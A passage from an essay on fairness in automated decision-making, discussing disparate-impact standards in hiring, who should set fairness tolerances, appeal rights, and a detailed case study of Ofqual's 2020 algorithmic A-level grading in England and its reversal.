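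The government's objection is partly an argument from individual fairness. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may quietly hire by race, and so treat two equally good applicants differently. This is a real danger if only the ratio matters, but much less of one if the employer responds by looking for a test that measures the job better, because such a test can help good applicants of every race. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes this view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

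The weakest part of the Justice Department's approach is that employers have to prove so little. The "useful" standard is close to the rational-basis test that let Massachusetts force Murgia to retire. Claimants already had to point to an alternative if the employer proved that its practice was necessary, but a rejected applicant has no access to the employer's data and can't train a rival model. Whoever has the data should have to do most of the searching for alternatives.

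### Who should set the tolerance

Setting a tolerance means deciding how much unfairness some people must put up with. An organisation that saves money from a looser tolerance should not set it alone, and nobody should choose it after seeing the results. A regulator could set it with expertise, but the next government may reverse its work, as the EEOC's guidelines show. A legislature could set it with more authority, but a majority can vote for a tolerance whose burden falls mostly on a minority. Lee and colleagues stress that fairness depends heavily on context, which is a reason not to use the same tolerance for loans, exams and jail.

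A reasonable compromise is for a public body to hear from the people likely to bear the departures, set an upper limit in advance, and publish how it measures departures. The organisation should still have to show that departures below the limit are necessary. Otherwise, a limit of 5 percent would let it misjudge 5 percent of people even when it could just as easily misjudge only 1 percent.

People who lose out also need reasons, because otherwise a borrower can't discover that the bank confused her with someone else of the same name. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, either in the refusal or on request. European data protection law generally gives people the right to challenge important decisions made entirely by computer and to have a human review them.

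Appeals take time, and confident people with educated parents are more likely to use them. An organisation can reduce this problem by reviewing borderline cases automatically. It should also extend the correction from a successful appeal to everyone in the same position. If one student wins because the marker misread a question, the board should correct the mark of every student affected, whether or not they complained.

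### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still had to produce grades for A levels, the qualifications that most English universities use to select students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out what the regulator did and why.

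Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. Their generous grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

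Ofqual therefore predicted each school's distribution of grades in each subject, using the school's past results and the earlier attainment of its current students. In large classes, this prediction determined how many students got each grade, and the teachers' ranking determined which students got them. When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest classes it used only those grades.

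Suppose two students were equally good at physics and their teachers predicted an A for both. One was in a class of four and kept her A. The other was third in a class of 30, at a school whose past results led Ofqual to predict only two As, so he got a B. Under a metric based on ability, the distance between them is 0, yet the first student was certain of a grade that the second could not get.

Ofqual had legitimate aims. It wanted grades to keep their value from year to year, and it wanted to keep students with strict teachers from losing out to students with generous ones. Adjusting teachers' grades was suited to both aims, at least for schools as a whole. The evidence that it worked for individuals was weaker. When Ofqual tested its approach on 2019 data, more than 90 percent of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a prediction of B counted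 as accurate for a student who had earned an A or a C, and one grade can decide a university place. These figures also excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject.

Small classes were exempted for a good reason, since no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of four people. But their teachers' grades may still have needed correction. If those teachers were as generous as the rest, their students received A* grades at nearly twice the usual rate, while the model held students in large classes close to that rate. Ofqual acknowledged that results had risen much more in some subjects because so many of their classes were small.

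Newspapers soon noticed that private schools, which have smaller classes, had gained most. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Ofqual's own check found no evidence that its process had introduced bias between demographic and socio-economic groups, but a student could still have a valid complaint about class size.

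The scheme failed most clearly at the necessity step. Removing the small classes' advantage would have been hard, because Ofqual could have estimated how generous their teachers were as a group but would often have lowered the wrong students' grades. Giving students in large classes a proper appeal would have been easier. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could have submitted coursework or mock exam papers, and Ofqual could have kept its adjustment for everyone else. Instead, the original rules let schools appeal over errors in data or procedure, and students couldn't challenge their teachers' judgement of them. Just before results day, ministers promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published the terms on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

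On balance, too, the scheme placed a heavy burden on the students it misjudged. Ofqual reported that 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, which left 36 in every 1,000 at least two grades away. Able students at schools with weak records bore much of the risk so that grades would keep their value for everyone.

Students received their results on 13 August and protests followed at once. Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual dropped the adjustment and gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the scheme. Ofqual had consulted beforehand and received 12,623 responses (Ofqual, 2020), but people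 react differently to a proposed method than to losing a university place. Many students objected to having their grades limited by what earlier students at their school had achieved, much as some people in Binns's study objected to predictions based on other people's behaviour.

The replacement departed from individual fairness too. It brought back the advantage of having a generous teacher, which Ofqual had set out to remove, and made 2020 grades hard to compare with those of other years. It was easier to justify in mid-August than it would have been in April, because universities were about to fill their places and nobody had time to build anything better. The government also lifted its temporary cap on student numbers that day, though it could have done so before the results came out. Lifting the cap made a wrong grade less likely to deprive a student of a place.
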